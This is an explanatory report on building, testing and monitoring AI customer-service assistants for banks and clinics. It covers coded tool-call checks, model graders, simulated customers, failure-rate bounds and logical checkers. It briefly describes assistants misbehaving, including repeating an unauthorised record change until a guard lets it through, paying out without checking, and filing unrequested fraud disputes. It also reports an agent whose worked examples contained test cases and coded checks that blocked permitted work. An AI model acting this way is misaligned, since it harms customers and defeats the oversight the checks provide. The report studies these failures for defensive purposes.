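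PolicyGuide can also fail to stop an unauthorised change. It removes the assistant's first unauthorised attempt to change a record, then stops intercepting until the customer writes again, so if the assistant immediately repeats the request, it goes through. If the second model fails with an error, the conversation continues without it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is no guarantee and should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

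Checks written in code are firmer, but they can also keep the assistant from completing permitted requests. The researchers also ran the airline tasks with ToolGuard, which converts a policy into coded checks on individual tools. The assistant handled requests for forbidden changes correctly in 97% of runs, up from 87% without any checks, but completed permitted changes in only 21%, down from 43%. For the $480 dispute, a similar result would mean that the assistant opens fewer improper cases but fails to help more customers with genuine ones, so an approver should ask for both figures.

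Coded limits do not necessarily restore repeatability either. In Dhage's *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), two models each did a loan-loss calculation and a contract-labelling task 100 times. Fixing the order of steps and allowing one tool per step made the recorded runs significantly more alike in one of the four combinations of model and task, and less alike in two. The actions and results were already nearly identical, but the wording of the plan that the model wrote before it started varied. When the code also required plans in a fixed format, at least 98% of runs matched in every combination. Part of that improvement came from a change in what was measured, because the new version logged the standardised plan instead of the model's own wording. A bank should decide beforehand whether "the same result" means the same dispute or the same text.

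### Having the model write the code beforehand

A bank can also have a model read the dispute policy and write the procedure as code. People test and review the code, and the bank then runs it for every customer. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this compilation in *Compiled AI*. In their system, the model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines that fit into tested templates. Each result must pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run, and a comparison with known correct answers before anyone can use it.

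The code passed all four stages for 96% of 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and filling in its details. The comparison with known answers caught the other 16 cases, so that code never went live. The finished code gave identical output every time, while calling a model for each task gave the same output in 95% of repeats.

For actions, an auditor regains almost everything a decision tree offered, including the ability to compare changes line by line. But the code may be harder to read. The generated functions scored 23.8 on a standard measure of the number of separate paths through code, compared with about 8 for code written by people. The security scan also missed a quarter of the deliberately unsafe samples. Most of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, a company in this business, and they deserve credit for publishing these figures.

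A compiled assistant also keeps prior approval if its wording comes from templates. But customers' messages are rarely tidy enough for code alone, so in practice the assistant usually still uses a model to read the input. In a second test, code without a model correctly extracted 20% of the key fields from invoices, compared with 80% when the code could call a model for that one task.

The same paper illustrates this with an insurance example. Before paying for a GLP-1 drug, which treats diabetes and obesity, an insurer may want to confirm that the patient needs it. A model reads a summary of the patient's chart and extracts four facts: whether they have type 2 diabetes, their average blood sugar (A1C), their body mass index (BMI), and whether a cheaper treatment has already failed. Code then approves the drug for anyone with type 2 diabetes and for anyone with a BMI of at least 30 for whom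 a cheaper treatment has failed. It denies everyone else.

The rule is easy to read and test. But if the chart mentions that the patient's mother has type 2 diabetes, and the model records this as the patient's own diagnosis, the code approves the drug. If the chart does not mention earlier treatment, the model must still return true or false, and "false" may lead to a denial. In both cases, the insurer could trace the decision even though it was based on something that nobody wrote in the chart.

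The published code also differs from its specification, which requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100. The code instead checks the A1C value, which plays no part in the decision, so a BMI of 300, perhaps from a misplaced decimal point, would count as at least 30. The code's log entry contains the decision and the version of the rules but not the four extracted facts, so an auditor could not tell from it which fact caused a denial. The code is an illustration in a paper, not a live insurance service, and a reviewer could fix both faults in minutes. Still, they are a good reason to have a person compare the code with the policy even after it has passed every automatic test.

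### The case against hybrids

This structure brings back some of the rigidity that made scripted bots frustrating. Zeng and Yan (2025), in *ADL*, argue that bots with rigid flows fail once users can say what they like, and that writing a flow for every possible interaction is slow "if not impossible". They prefer to describe most of the service in ordinary language and let a model interpret it. Their evidence is mainly a set of example bots, but many of the complaints to the CFPB fit their description. A flow that starts with a login would not work for the person with a debt notice and no account, whether or not a language model reads the messages.

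The more practical objection is upkeep, because somebody has to change the flows whenever the bank changes a product, a form or a fee. Borovkov and colleagues avoided this by training a model on records of what support staff clicked and wrote. Automating part of a new process took about two weeks and required no hand-written rules. In live tests, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff, and staff time per customer fell by 39% compared with staff working unaided. A version that suggested steps to staff used 16% less of their time than a chatbot with scripted steps. Blind reviews found no significant change in how well either system resolved customers' problems.

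Those are strong results, but an auditor would still find such a system hard to accept for disputes. When the model skips a step, nobody can point to the rule it broke, because there is only a record of what staff usually did. If staff often forgot to tell customers about a right, the model would probably learn to leave it out too.

The safety of a hybrid also depends on which procedures the bank has written. Coded checks protect the $480 customer because somebody at the bank planned for disputed card payments. A customer whose adult son used the card without permission may fit neither the fraud procedure nor the one for disputes with shops. The bank can send such cases to a person, but then handling the hardest conversations depends on having enough staff available.

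*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends coded procedures on the grounds that a model's errors compound. If a model makes the right choice 99% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. A better model raises that figure but can't guarantee success, whereas a loop written in code runs 20 times. The paper limits this claim to work with a known structure and accepts that open-ended tasks may suit a model that plans for itself.

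That limit seems a sensible basis for choosing. The law already sets deadlines for card disputes, so the bank has to know its procedure with or without an assistant, and writing it as a flow adds fairly little work. The same goes for blocking a card or sending money. Questions about travel, fees or how to read a statement vary much more, and a wrong answer usually does less harm, so a model can reasonably write the reply from approved sources. The bank can then reserve the planning design for combinations of problems that its flows do not cover, with coded checks on every tool that changes a record.

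The table assumes that the bank stores every message, model output, tool call and result. All five designs can then provide a complete record, so the table covers only the other five properties. Wherever a model interprets the customer's message, the bank can test its interpretation only on a sample.

| What the model does | What survives for actions | What survives for wording | Main advantage | Typical failure |
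|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an approved reply | All five, since ordinary code runs every button | Prior approval, traceability to the text's owner, and change comparison of the texts | No customer reads an unapproved sentence | An approved reply to the wrong question |
| Issues commands | All five, once the commands are fixed | The same as for approved replies, unless a model rephrases or writes them | The procedure cannot skip a step | Code runs the wrong procedure after a misreading |
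| Writes replies from approved sources | Whatever the design that runs the actions provides | Prior approval and change comparison of the sources only; partial traceability | Answers to follow-up questions that no writer expected | A reply that drops or merges conditions |
| Plans and calls tools behind coded checks | Prior approval, exhaustive testing and change comparison of each check, but not of the order of actions | Little beyond approval of any sources and inserted text | Handles combinations of problems without a written flow | A skipped step that triggers no check |
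| Writes code before launch | All five for the reviewed code | Prior approval, traceability and change comparison if the code uses fixed templates | People can read the rules before they run | A wrong extracted fact, or a rule missing from the code |

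## Testing before release when the replies cannot be listed

To test an assistant on a sample of conversations, the bank defines failure, builds test cases, has real or simulated customers bring them to the assistant, and grades the conversations. It then estimates how often the assistant fails, with a margin of error, and compares that rate with a limit it set beforehand. Exhaustive testing of a decision tree, by contrast, showed that every path worked.

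### Defining a failure

Two graders should be able to apply the definition of a failure and reach the same verdict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives some usable definitions for customer service. An assistant fails if it refunds more than the customer paid, gives account access to someone who has provided only a name, or bends a rule because the customer threatens to complain. Cancelling something the customer did not ask to cancel is a failure, but refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids is not. For the $480 payment, the bank might count as failures a missed dispute, a dispute over the wrong payment, a false statement that a dispute exists, and a wrong deadline.

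An assistant can record a dispute correctly and still fail to tell the customer what the law requires. Under Regulation E, a bank that requires written confirmation of a dispute reported orally must say so at the time and give the address for sending it. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two assistants that file identical disputes, though only one gives this notice. A tester who checked only the dispute system would pass both.

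One study graded results and process separately on 120 simulated tasks from six regulated fields. Seven models reached the right result in 69% of runs, but reached it and followed the required process in only 14% of runs. The figures were 94% and 6% in banking, and 81% and 18% in insurance.

The gap partly reflects strict grading. A single lapse fails a run, and some of the required steps come from institutions' own workflows, not from law. But a bank that graded only results would have missed nearly all of these lapses. A bank can prevent some of them without a better model by having code insert the notice.

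### Building the cases

The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench family, from the customer service AI company Sierra. In each task, an assistant talks to a simulated customer, uses tools, and has to leave a database in the right state. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added an invented bank with 698 policy and product documents and 97 tasks, including disputes. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked every expected result and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. After running the models, the team checked the conversations for unintended shortcuts.

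A bank needs similar checks, because answer keys are often wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a public leaderboard for AI agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as incorrect keys and contradictory policies. The bank also has to keep the test cases out of the assistant's instructions. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that the leaderboard withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained test cases.

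Some test customers should be dishonest, because a test set with only honest customers would reward an assistant for being too helpful. In *FraudBench* (2026), a caller tries to get a banking assistant to do something unsafe, so the right result may be a refusal or a transfer to a person.

### Simulated customers

During a test, another language model usually plays the customer, following a brief that the assistant cannot see. For the $480 case, the brief might say that the customer noticed the payment this morning and will mention only if asked that their son borrows the card. Shi and colleagues also write fixed rules for important moments. In one task, if the assistant freezes all three debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them was in a jacket pocket. Annotators checked 194 of the simulated conversations and found four in which the customer made an error that could have prevented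 success.

A simulator can follow its brief correctly and still behave unlike a customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was also polite in about half its turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulators tended to supply all the details at once, so the assistant had less need to ask for them.

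The participants were paid to play a role, and customers who have just lost $480 may be harder still to deal with. The researchers also instructed one simulator to behave more like the participants. Some of its behaviors became closer to theirs, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the assistant's success rate moved by up to nine percentage points. The assistant was GPT-4o, now an old model. With real Americans, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulators also predicted its results less accurately for the second group, so a bank that tested only with simulators could miss this gap.

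Simulated tests sometimes underestimate the assistant. On the tasks it had never completed with a simulator, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. A bank therefore can't correct its simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the broad test with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For a bank, those people should include some with limited English and some who have disputed a payment.

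### Grading with a model

Code can check whether a dispute was filed and whether the customer confirmed it first. Judging whether a reply was misleading requires reading the conversation. With thousands of conversations to read, banks will probably use a model grader, a language model that judges whether another model's reply met a standard.

Model graders make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the grader flags real failures at a rate of sensitivity × θ and good conversations at a rate of (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). Adding the two gives the flagged rate, and solving for θ gives

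θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which dates from 1978. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of conversations as failures. The true rate is then 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 conversations, the grader flags 300, of which about 102 are real failures and 198 are false alarms, and it misses another 11.

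The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 3% of conversations flagged, the estimate would be zero at 97% specificity and 2.2% at 99%. The bank has to estimate specificity by having people grade some of the same conversations, and Lee and colleagues' margin of error includes the uncertainty from that sample. By their formula, people would need to grade about 3,800 good conversations for the bank to estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point, even with unlimited test conversations.

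Having people read the 300 flagged conversations would be cheaper. If they confirm 102 failures, the bank can divide that number by the grader's 90% sensitivity to estimate about 113 failures per 10,000 conversations, without needing the specificity. The bank still needs a set of known failures to measure what share the grader misses.

Real graders can be much weaker than the one in this example. When an expert reviewed 120 of the CXBench conversations, the model grader had caught 83 of the 93 failures and passed 23 of the 27 good conversations, a specificity of only 85%. That is adequate when most runs fail, as they did there. (The expert failed even more runs than the grader did, so harsh grading by the model does not explain the low scores.) But if 1% of a bank's conversations were failures, that grader would catch 89 real failures in every 10,000 conversations and raise about 1,470 false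 alarms.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. Reusing a grader's measured error rates for a different assistant also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both assistants. That may well be false if the old assistant's failures were clumsy and the new one's are fluent.

### What a clean test run proves

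Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is p, and a tester runs n independent conversations without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

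If 300 test conversations about unrecognised payments produce no failures, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. With 100,000 such conversations a year, it could still fail up to 1,000 customers. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If two fail, it needs about 63,000 with no further failures, because the probability of two or fewer failures is 5% when the expected number is about 6.3.

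Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 500 failures a year across the bank's 5 million conversations, and most tests are far too small to show a rate that low. An assistant that completed all 97 of the banking tasks would have shown only that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator may not mean zero failures, since the figure could be rounded.

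The tests also have to be independent, which a bank can easily get wrong. A tester might write 300 situations and have a model reword each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 conversations. These are not independent, because an assistant that handles a situation in one wording will usually handle it in others. In Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, eight agents kept between 84% and 98% of their accuracy after testers reworded the prompts. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 conversations count as about 594 independent ones. The bound is then 0.5%, about fifty times higher than 30,000 independent conversations would give.

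Rewording is still useful for finding phrases that confuse the assistant, but reworded cases should not count towards n. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) suggests treating a case as new if a safety rule written for the existing case would not carry over to it. By that standard, a payment made by the customer's son is a new case, while "I never made this" is a variant of "this wasn't me".

Customers' questions also change after the tests are written. A shop may leak its customers' card numbers, or the bank may launch a new account, and customers will ask about things that no test case mentions. Suppose 5% of live conversations are of kinds the tests never covered, and the assistant fails in 1% of those. That adds 2,500 failures a year, five times the number that the bound of 1 in 10,000 allows. Fraudsters make this worse because they look for failures and repeat them. Testers therefore have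 to keep adding cases from live messages, as well as retesting after updates.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes basing the release decision on a failure budget, a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests. Critical failures count three times and low-severity ones half, so one missed fraud report counts as much as six trivial slips, a ratio most banks would probably reject. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) is stricter, requiring every safety case to pass all of its repeated trials and forbidding anyone to drop a failing case to get a release through.

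That is a good rule, but once a case fails, developers will adjust the assistant until it passes. Passing that case is then weak evidence of how the assistant will handle customers the developers have not seen. A bank that wants to use the 3/n bound after a repair has to draw fresh cases.

### Scores on customer service benchmarks

The τ-bench family began with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and its 2025 version added telecom support. The banking tasks are part of τ³-bench, which the maintainers released in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Results often include pass^k, the probability that an assistant completes a task in all k independent attempts. Customers usually get one attempt, so if an assistant completes a task three times out of four, it fails a quarter of the customers who need that task done.

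In the tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT 5.4 without added checks succeeded on 80% of single attempts at retail tasks and completed 60% of the tasks all four times. If every task were equally hard, it would have completed only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of them all four times. The difference suggests that it handles some tasks almost every time and others rarely. For the same reason, a tester learns less from four attempts at one task than from single attempts at four different tasks.

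| Tasks | Model | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT 5.4 | 80% | 60% |
| Airline | GPT 5.4 | 64% | 46% |
| Telecom | GPT 5.4 | 38% | 19% |
| Banking, at launch in March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Banking, by December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not given |

The first three rows come from Kang and colleagues, the next two from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, and the last from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than a point behind. The best single-attempt score on the banking tasks has doubled in nine months. Sierra reports scores above 80% for leading models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, well above two of the three GPT 5.4 results here. Because setups differ, an approver should not compare a vendor's score with someone else's without checking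 who played the customer.

The banking tasks are hard partly because the assistant starts without the rules and has to find them among the 698 documents. But even when Shi and colleagues gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best model completed only 39.7% of the tasks on a single attempt. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically refuses limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first, but many models followed the order in which the customer asked. In another, the customer says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money, and many models paid without checking. Sierra also found models that replaced a card as asked and then filed a fraud dispute nobody had requested.

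A score of 51% does not mean that a bank's own assistant would fail half its customers. The researchers chose difficult tasks, which needed more than nine tool calls on average, and a bank that keeps its dispute procedure in code removes many of these ways to fail. A score of 100% would not be enough for approval either, since an assistant that fails one attempt in ten at a task still has a 66% chance of passing four in a row. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) notes that repeated success also differs from agreement between runs, because an assistant can give the same wrong answer every time.

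### Simulated patients and clinicians' rubrics

A clinic can test a symptom adviser in the same way, with clinicians writing the cases and the marking guide. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations on topics ranging from emergency referrals to global health, and graders score the models' replies against rubrics that physicians wrote.

One test case could be the patient whose chest has felt tight since yesterday and who asks for an appointment on Thursday. A clinician could write a brief for a simulated patient who feels the tightness when climbing stairs and has had heart surgery, but mentions neither unless asked. The rubric might require the assistant to ask about exertion and past heart problems, and to send the patient to emergency care instead of offering a Thursday appointment. Clinicians would then grade a sample of the conversations without seeing the model grader's verdicts.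 Comparing the two sets of grades gives the clinic the model grader's sensitivity and specificity, which it needs for the correction.

An overly cooperative simulator would do more damage here than in banking. If the simulator opens with "my chest is tight on the stairs and I've had heart surgery", the assistant passes the test without asking anything. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, so the clinic would need to do its own comparison of the simulator with real people.

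Testing also requires large samples. If the assistant handles 300 different urgent cases and never tells a patient to wait, the clinic can claim an error rate below 1%. If nurses got two of the same 300 cases wrong, the clinic still could not conclude that the assistant is safer, because a difference of two could easily be chance.

### Is a measured rate better evidence than a path test?

Defenders of generative assistants can reply that nobody tested most scripted bots on real free text either. A tester who ran all 243 paths through a dispute menu learned that each button worked, but not how many customers with an unrecognised payment pressed the right ones. Testers did try retrieval-template bots on real messages, but sometimes on only about 300. On this view, generative assistants look worse only because testers now measure their failure rate, which is better evidence than any from the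 old audits.

This seems right about frequency. The doom-loop complaints and the Tessa transcripts both involved replies that could have passed a path test. The bank can also check directly by running the old bot on the same sampled conversations. If the old bot misses 5% of disputes and the new assistant misses 0.5%, then out of 100,000 customers with a dispute, the number missed falls from 5,000 to 500. An approver who rejected the new assistant because its replies cannot be listed would leave 4,500 people worse off.

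Testing a sample of conversations can put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate, but it can't show how bad the worst failure will be. A scripted bot cannot tell customers to move their savings to another account unless its approved text includes that instruction. After 30,000 simulated conversations without a failure, a bank testing a generative assistant knows only that such a reply is rare among customers like those it simulated. The measured rate also goes out of date as customers change, unlike the results of testing every path through a script.

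A bank can get some of the benefits of both scripted bots and learned policies by using a hybrid assistant, where only the model's part needs sampling. If the model only turns messages into commands, that sampling also takes less work. Each test pairs a real customer message with the command it should produce, so code can grade the result, and the bank needs neither a simulated customer nor a model grader for that step.

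## Checking replies and actions while the assistant runs

Tests before release miss some failures, so banks also run guardrails on live conversations. Code can compare a tool call exactly with the bank's records, but checking a sentence requires interpreting it first, nearly always with a trained model that makes errors of its own.

### Rules on tool calls

The strongest guardrails are coded checks on tool calls, like the one on `open_dispute`. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for such checks in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that any tool call their checker allows satisfies the written rules. Some rules depend on earlier events, such as whether the customer has confirmed the exact change.

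The checker blocks a call if the data needed to apply a rule is missing, whereas PolicyGuide lets the conversation continue when its second model fails. Each confirmation covers one action with the details the customer saw, and can be used only once. The checker also records each call before running it, so a slow response from the dispute system can't lead the assistant to open a second dispute.

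The researchers tested 45 rules on retail, airline and telecom tasks from the τ-bench family, using five small models. Without the checker, at least 33 forbidden calls changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 conversations; with it, none did. The assistants completed 70.9% of tasks when told which rule each refused call had broken, compared with 72.7% without the checker, a difference that could be due to chance. Refusals without a reason lowered the figure further, to 68.9%.

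The proof depends on assumptions that an auditor has to check separately. The rules must match the bank's policy, the data must come from systems the model cannot alter, and every call must pass through the checker. In the experiment, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, a problem that a real button avoids.

The proof also covers only tool calls. In separate tests where attackers tried to manipulate the assistant, attacks that did their harm through the reply succeeded in 30% of customer service and travel conversations with the checker and 41% without it.

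*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts the rules from the assistant's instructions and tool descriptions, in Cedar, a language for permission rules. A program then catches syntax errors and contradictions, but another model judges whether the draft matches the original instructions. A person should repeat that last check, as with code that a model writes before launch.

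### Checks on text, and their false alarms

A text classifier scores each reply for a category such as medical advice or insults, and the software stops replies that score above a threshold. A source-support checker compares the reply with the passages the model received. The published tools MiniCheck and RefChecker break a reply into separate claims and check each one against the source.

Neither kind proves that a particular reply is right. Suppose 0.5% of the bank's 100,000 daily replies are bad, and a checker flags 90% of bad replies and 2% of good ones. It flags 450 bad replies and misses 50. It also flags 1,990 good replies, so only about 18% of the 2,440 flagged replies are bad.

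This checker is still worth having because it removes 90% of the bad replies. But it misses 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year, and each reply it wrongly stops leaves a customer with a fallback text or a wait. As the assistant improves, a smaller share of the checker's alarms will be right. If only 0.05% of replies were bad, the same checker would catch 45 and wrongly stop 1,999, so about 2% of its alarms would be right.

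A second checker helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would cut missed replies from 50 to 5 a day but nearly double the number wrongly stopped, to about 3,940. If both checkers miss the same fluent, plausible errors, the bank could wrongly stop most of those extra replies and still miss close to 50 a day.

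A reply that matches its source can still be wrong by the time the customer reads it, for example if a fee changes after the software retrieves it. In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a customer service agent on a financial platform that correctly answered a question about resetting identity verification, then repeated the answer later in the conversation, when the user needed something else. Their system checks each reply against the current state of the account and conversation before sending it. Their tests, on 616 cases they wrote themselves, show that the code follows its specification but not that customers get better answers. A bank can easily apply the idea to disputes by having its software look up whether a dispute is open just before sending a reply that mentions one.

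### A logical check on the $480 dispute

A logical checker starts from formulas that people or models have written from the bank's policy. It translates each reply into the same vocabulary, then runs a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. For a disputed debit card payment, the policy might contain two rules:

```
Rule 1: debit AND NOT credited  →  limit = 10 business days
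Rule 2: debit AND credited      →  limit = 45 days
```

Here `credited` means the bank has credited the account while it investigates. Suppose the assistant writes, "You paid by debit card, so we have to finish investigating within ten business days." A model translates this into a premise, `debit`, and a claim, `limit = 10 business days`.

The solver first looks for a case in which the rules and the premise are true but the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim follows from the policy and the verdict is "valid". Here the claim is false if the bank credits the account, because the limit is then 45 days. The solver then looks for a case in which the rules, the premise and the claim are all true. If it found none, the verdict would be "invalid", but the claim is true if the bank gives no credit. The reply is therefore consistent with the policy but does not follow from it, and the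 solver can return both cases to the model that wrote the reply.

The model might then write, "We have ten business days, or up to 45 days if we credit your account while we investigate." Both claims follow from the rules, so the new verdict is "valid". A source-support checker could easily have passed the original sentence, because the bank's page mentions ten business days.

The translation can be wrong even when the solver makes no mistake. The two rules above are incomplete, because Regulation E allows 90 days instead of 45 for some payments, including debit card purchases. If nobody adds that exception, the checker will certify the wrong limit for those payments. The model may also set `debit` to true because the customer wrote "my card", even though the payment was on a credit card.

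Some sentences can't be translated into the checker's logic. If a reply ends with "You don't need to do anything else", but the bank requires written confirmation, the checker can catch the error only if it has a variable for written confirmation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system that translates written requirements into logic, identifies missing vocabulary as the main obstacle to formalising driving law. The system scored 96% and 100% on two sets of test sentences, but only after the researchers had removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and a bank can't easily remove the ambiguous parts of its policy.

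### How well one commercial checker works

Amazon sells a logical checker called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the checker's developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, had three models translate each answer into formal logic and normally required all three translations to agree. They ran 563 questions and answers about written policies through the checker three times each.

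They report 99.4% soundness, defined as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on that measure. The approval rates for bad and good answers are more useful. The checker approved 10 of 558 bad answers (1.8%) and only 169 of 1,131 good ones (14.9%). Its accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, was 42.4%.

| Checker | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved |
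|---|---|---|
| Logical checker, three matching translations | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Logical checker, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% |
| Three model graders, all approving | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| RefChecker | 76.0% | 24.6% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% |

With one translation, the logical checker did about as well as three model graders that had to agree, so much of its low error rate comes from requiring agreement. Its other advantage is that an auditor can read the translated claim and the rules behind the verdict. The developers ran the competing tools themselves. They made most of the bad answers by removing or changing conditions in good ones, but real assistants may make other kinds of mistakes.

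Those results came from policies that no person had corrected. In a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy, reviewers spent several hours fixing the formulas. One problem was a general rule against refunds for passengers who did not travel, with exceptions in a different part of the document. After the repairs, the checker approved 20 of 44 good answers, up from 11, and none of 18 bad ones, down from two. With only 18 bad answers tested, the true false approval rate could still be about 15%, and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while making the repairs.

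If the bank held back every reply without a "valid" verdict, and its replies resembled the main test, it would stop about 84,700 good replies a day. It could first ask a model to revise the replies that the checker didn't approve. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share approved from 9% to 46%. But each check takes 5 to 15 seconds, so checking the original and three revisions would take 20 to 60 seconds. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the service supports only US English and reports its findings without blocking anything, so the bank has to write the code that stops a reply. A sensible use would be to check replies on a few subjects with exact rules, such as dispute deadlines.

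### Violations that unfold over a conversation

Some rules concern the order of events, which a check on a single reply can miss. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, divide the work between a model and a logical monitor. After each step, the model labels which facts are true, and the monitor updates a formula about the sequence. For the card dispute, the formula might be:

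```
(NOT dispute_opened) UNTIL customer_confirmed
```

The monitor reports that the rule is satisfied if the customer confirms before the dispute opens, and reports a violation if the dispute opens first. Until one of these happens, the verdict stays open. The monitor can never report a violation of a rule such as "the customer eventually gets a decision", because the decision might still come, so the bank has to write a deadline into the rule.

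In three simulated tasks (delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and measuring a temperature), the monitor matched or beat the largest models acting as graders, even when a small model did the labelling. Giving the graders correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their results, which suggests that their difficulty was in following the sequence.

In a further test on invented sequences, a grader had to decide whether one event eventually followed another. The gap between the events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and fell close to guessing as it grew. Larger models coped until the rule became more complex. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind today's best, so current graders can probably handle longer gaps. They may have little trouble with a chat of seven replies, but a dispute can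 run for weeks over several chats.

The monitor's verdicts are certain only if the labels are perfect. The models labelled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in the temperature task but only 77% to 79% in the truck task. A bank can avoid labelling errors for some facts by taking them from logs of button presses and tool calls, but a model still has to label others, such as whether the assistant explained the deadline.

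### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

Banks can also give a model grader the text of a rule and ask whether a reply complies. This assumes that the grader applies the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Verdict Without the Rule*, using five models and cases from 20 areas, including data protection and money laundering. They kept each case the same but deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or changed "must" to "must not".

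The four general-purpose models changed only 7% to 9% of their verdicts. They were correct about 90% to 92% of the time with the rule and 88% to 92% without it. The fifth model, Llama Guard, is a classifier trained on 14 fixed safety categories. When given these rules instead of those categories, it changed about 1% of its verdicts and was correct 51% of the time, so a ready-made safety classifier may not be able to enforce a bank's dispute policy.

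A simple explanation for the other four is that the cases made the answer obvious. If a company sells patients' records without asking, a model hardly needs the rule. In a separate analysis of cases where deleting the rule had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of verdicts. The researchers take this as a sign that models use the rule when it matters, but the evidence is fairly weak. They selected these cases because the verdict had already changed once, and only one of the four models clearly exceeded the rate expected by chance.

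The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which may have cut off the part that mattered. The models were mostly small and are now old. The one model tested on a set of contract questions changed 32% of its verdicts, so the result depends a lot on the material.

The method is still useful for a bank because it costs little and needs no answer key. Suppose the bank shortens its deadline for replacing a card from five days to three. A grader that learned the usual answer in training might go on approving "within five days". The bank can have the grader check the same replies under the old rule and the new one, and look for verdicts that should have changed but didn't.

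### Deciding which rules code can check

Somebody has to sort the bank's rules into those that code can check and those that need judgement. Code can check "Finish within ten business days" by comparing two dates, while checking "Explain the decision clearly" requires reading the explanation and judging it. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort 832 conditions, including some from the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules for a working credit agent. Including repeated tests and reworded instructions, the models produced about 22,000 labels.

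The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. Of the 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable by code, and Llama classified 145.

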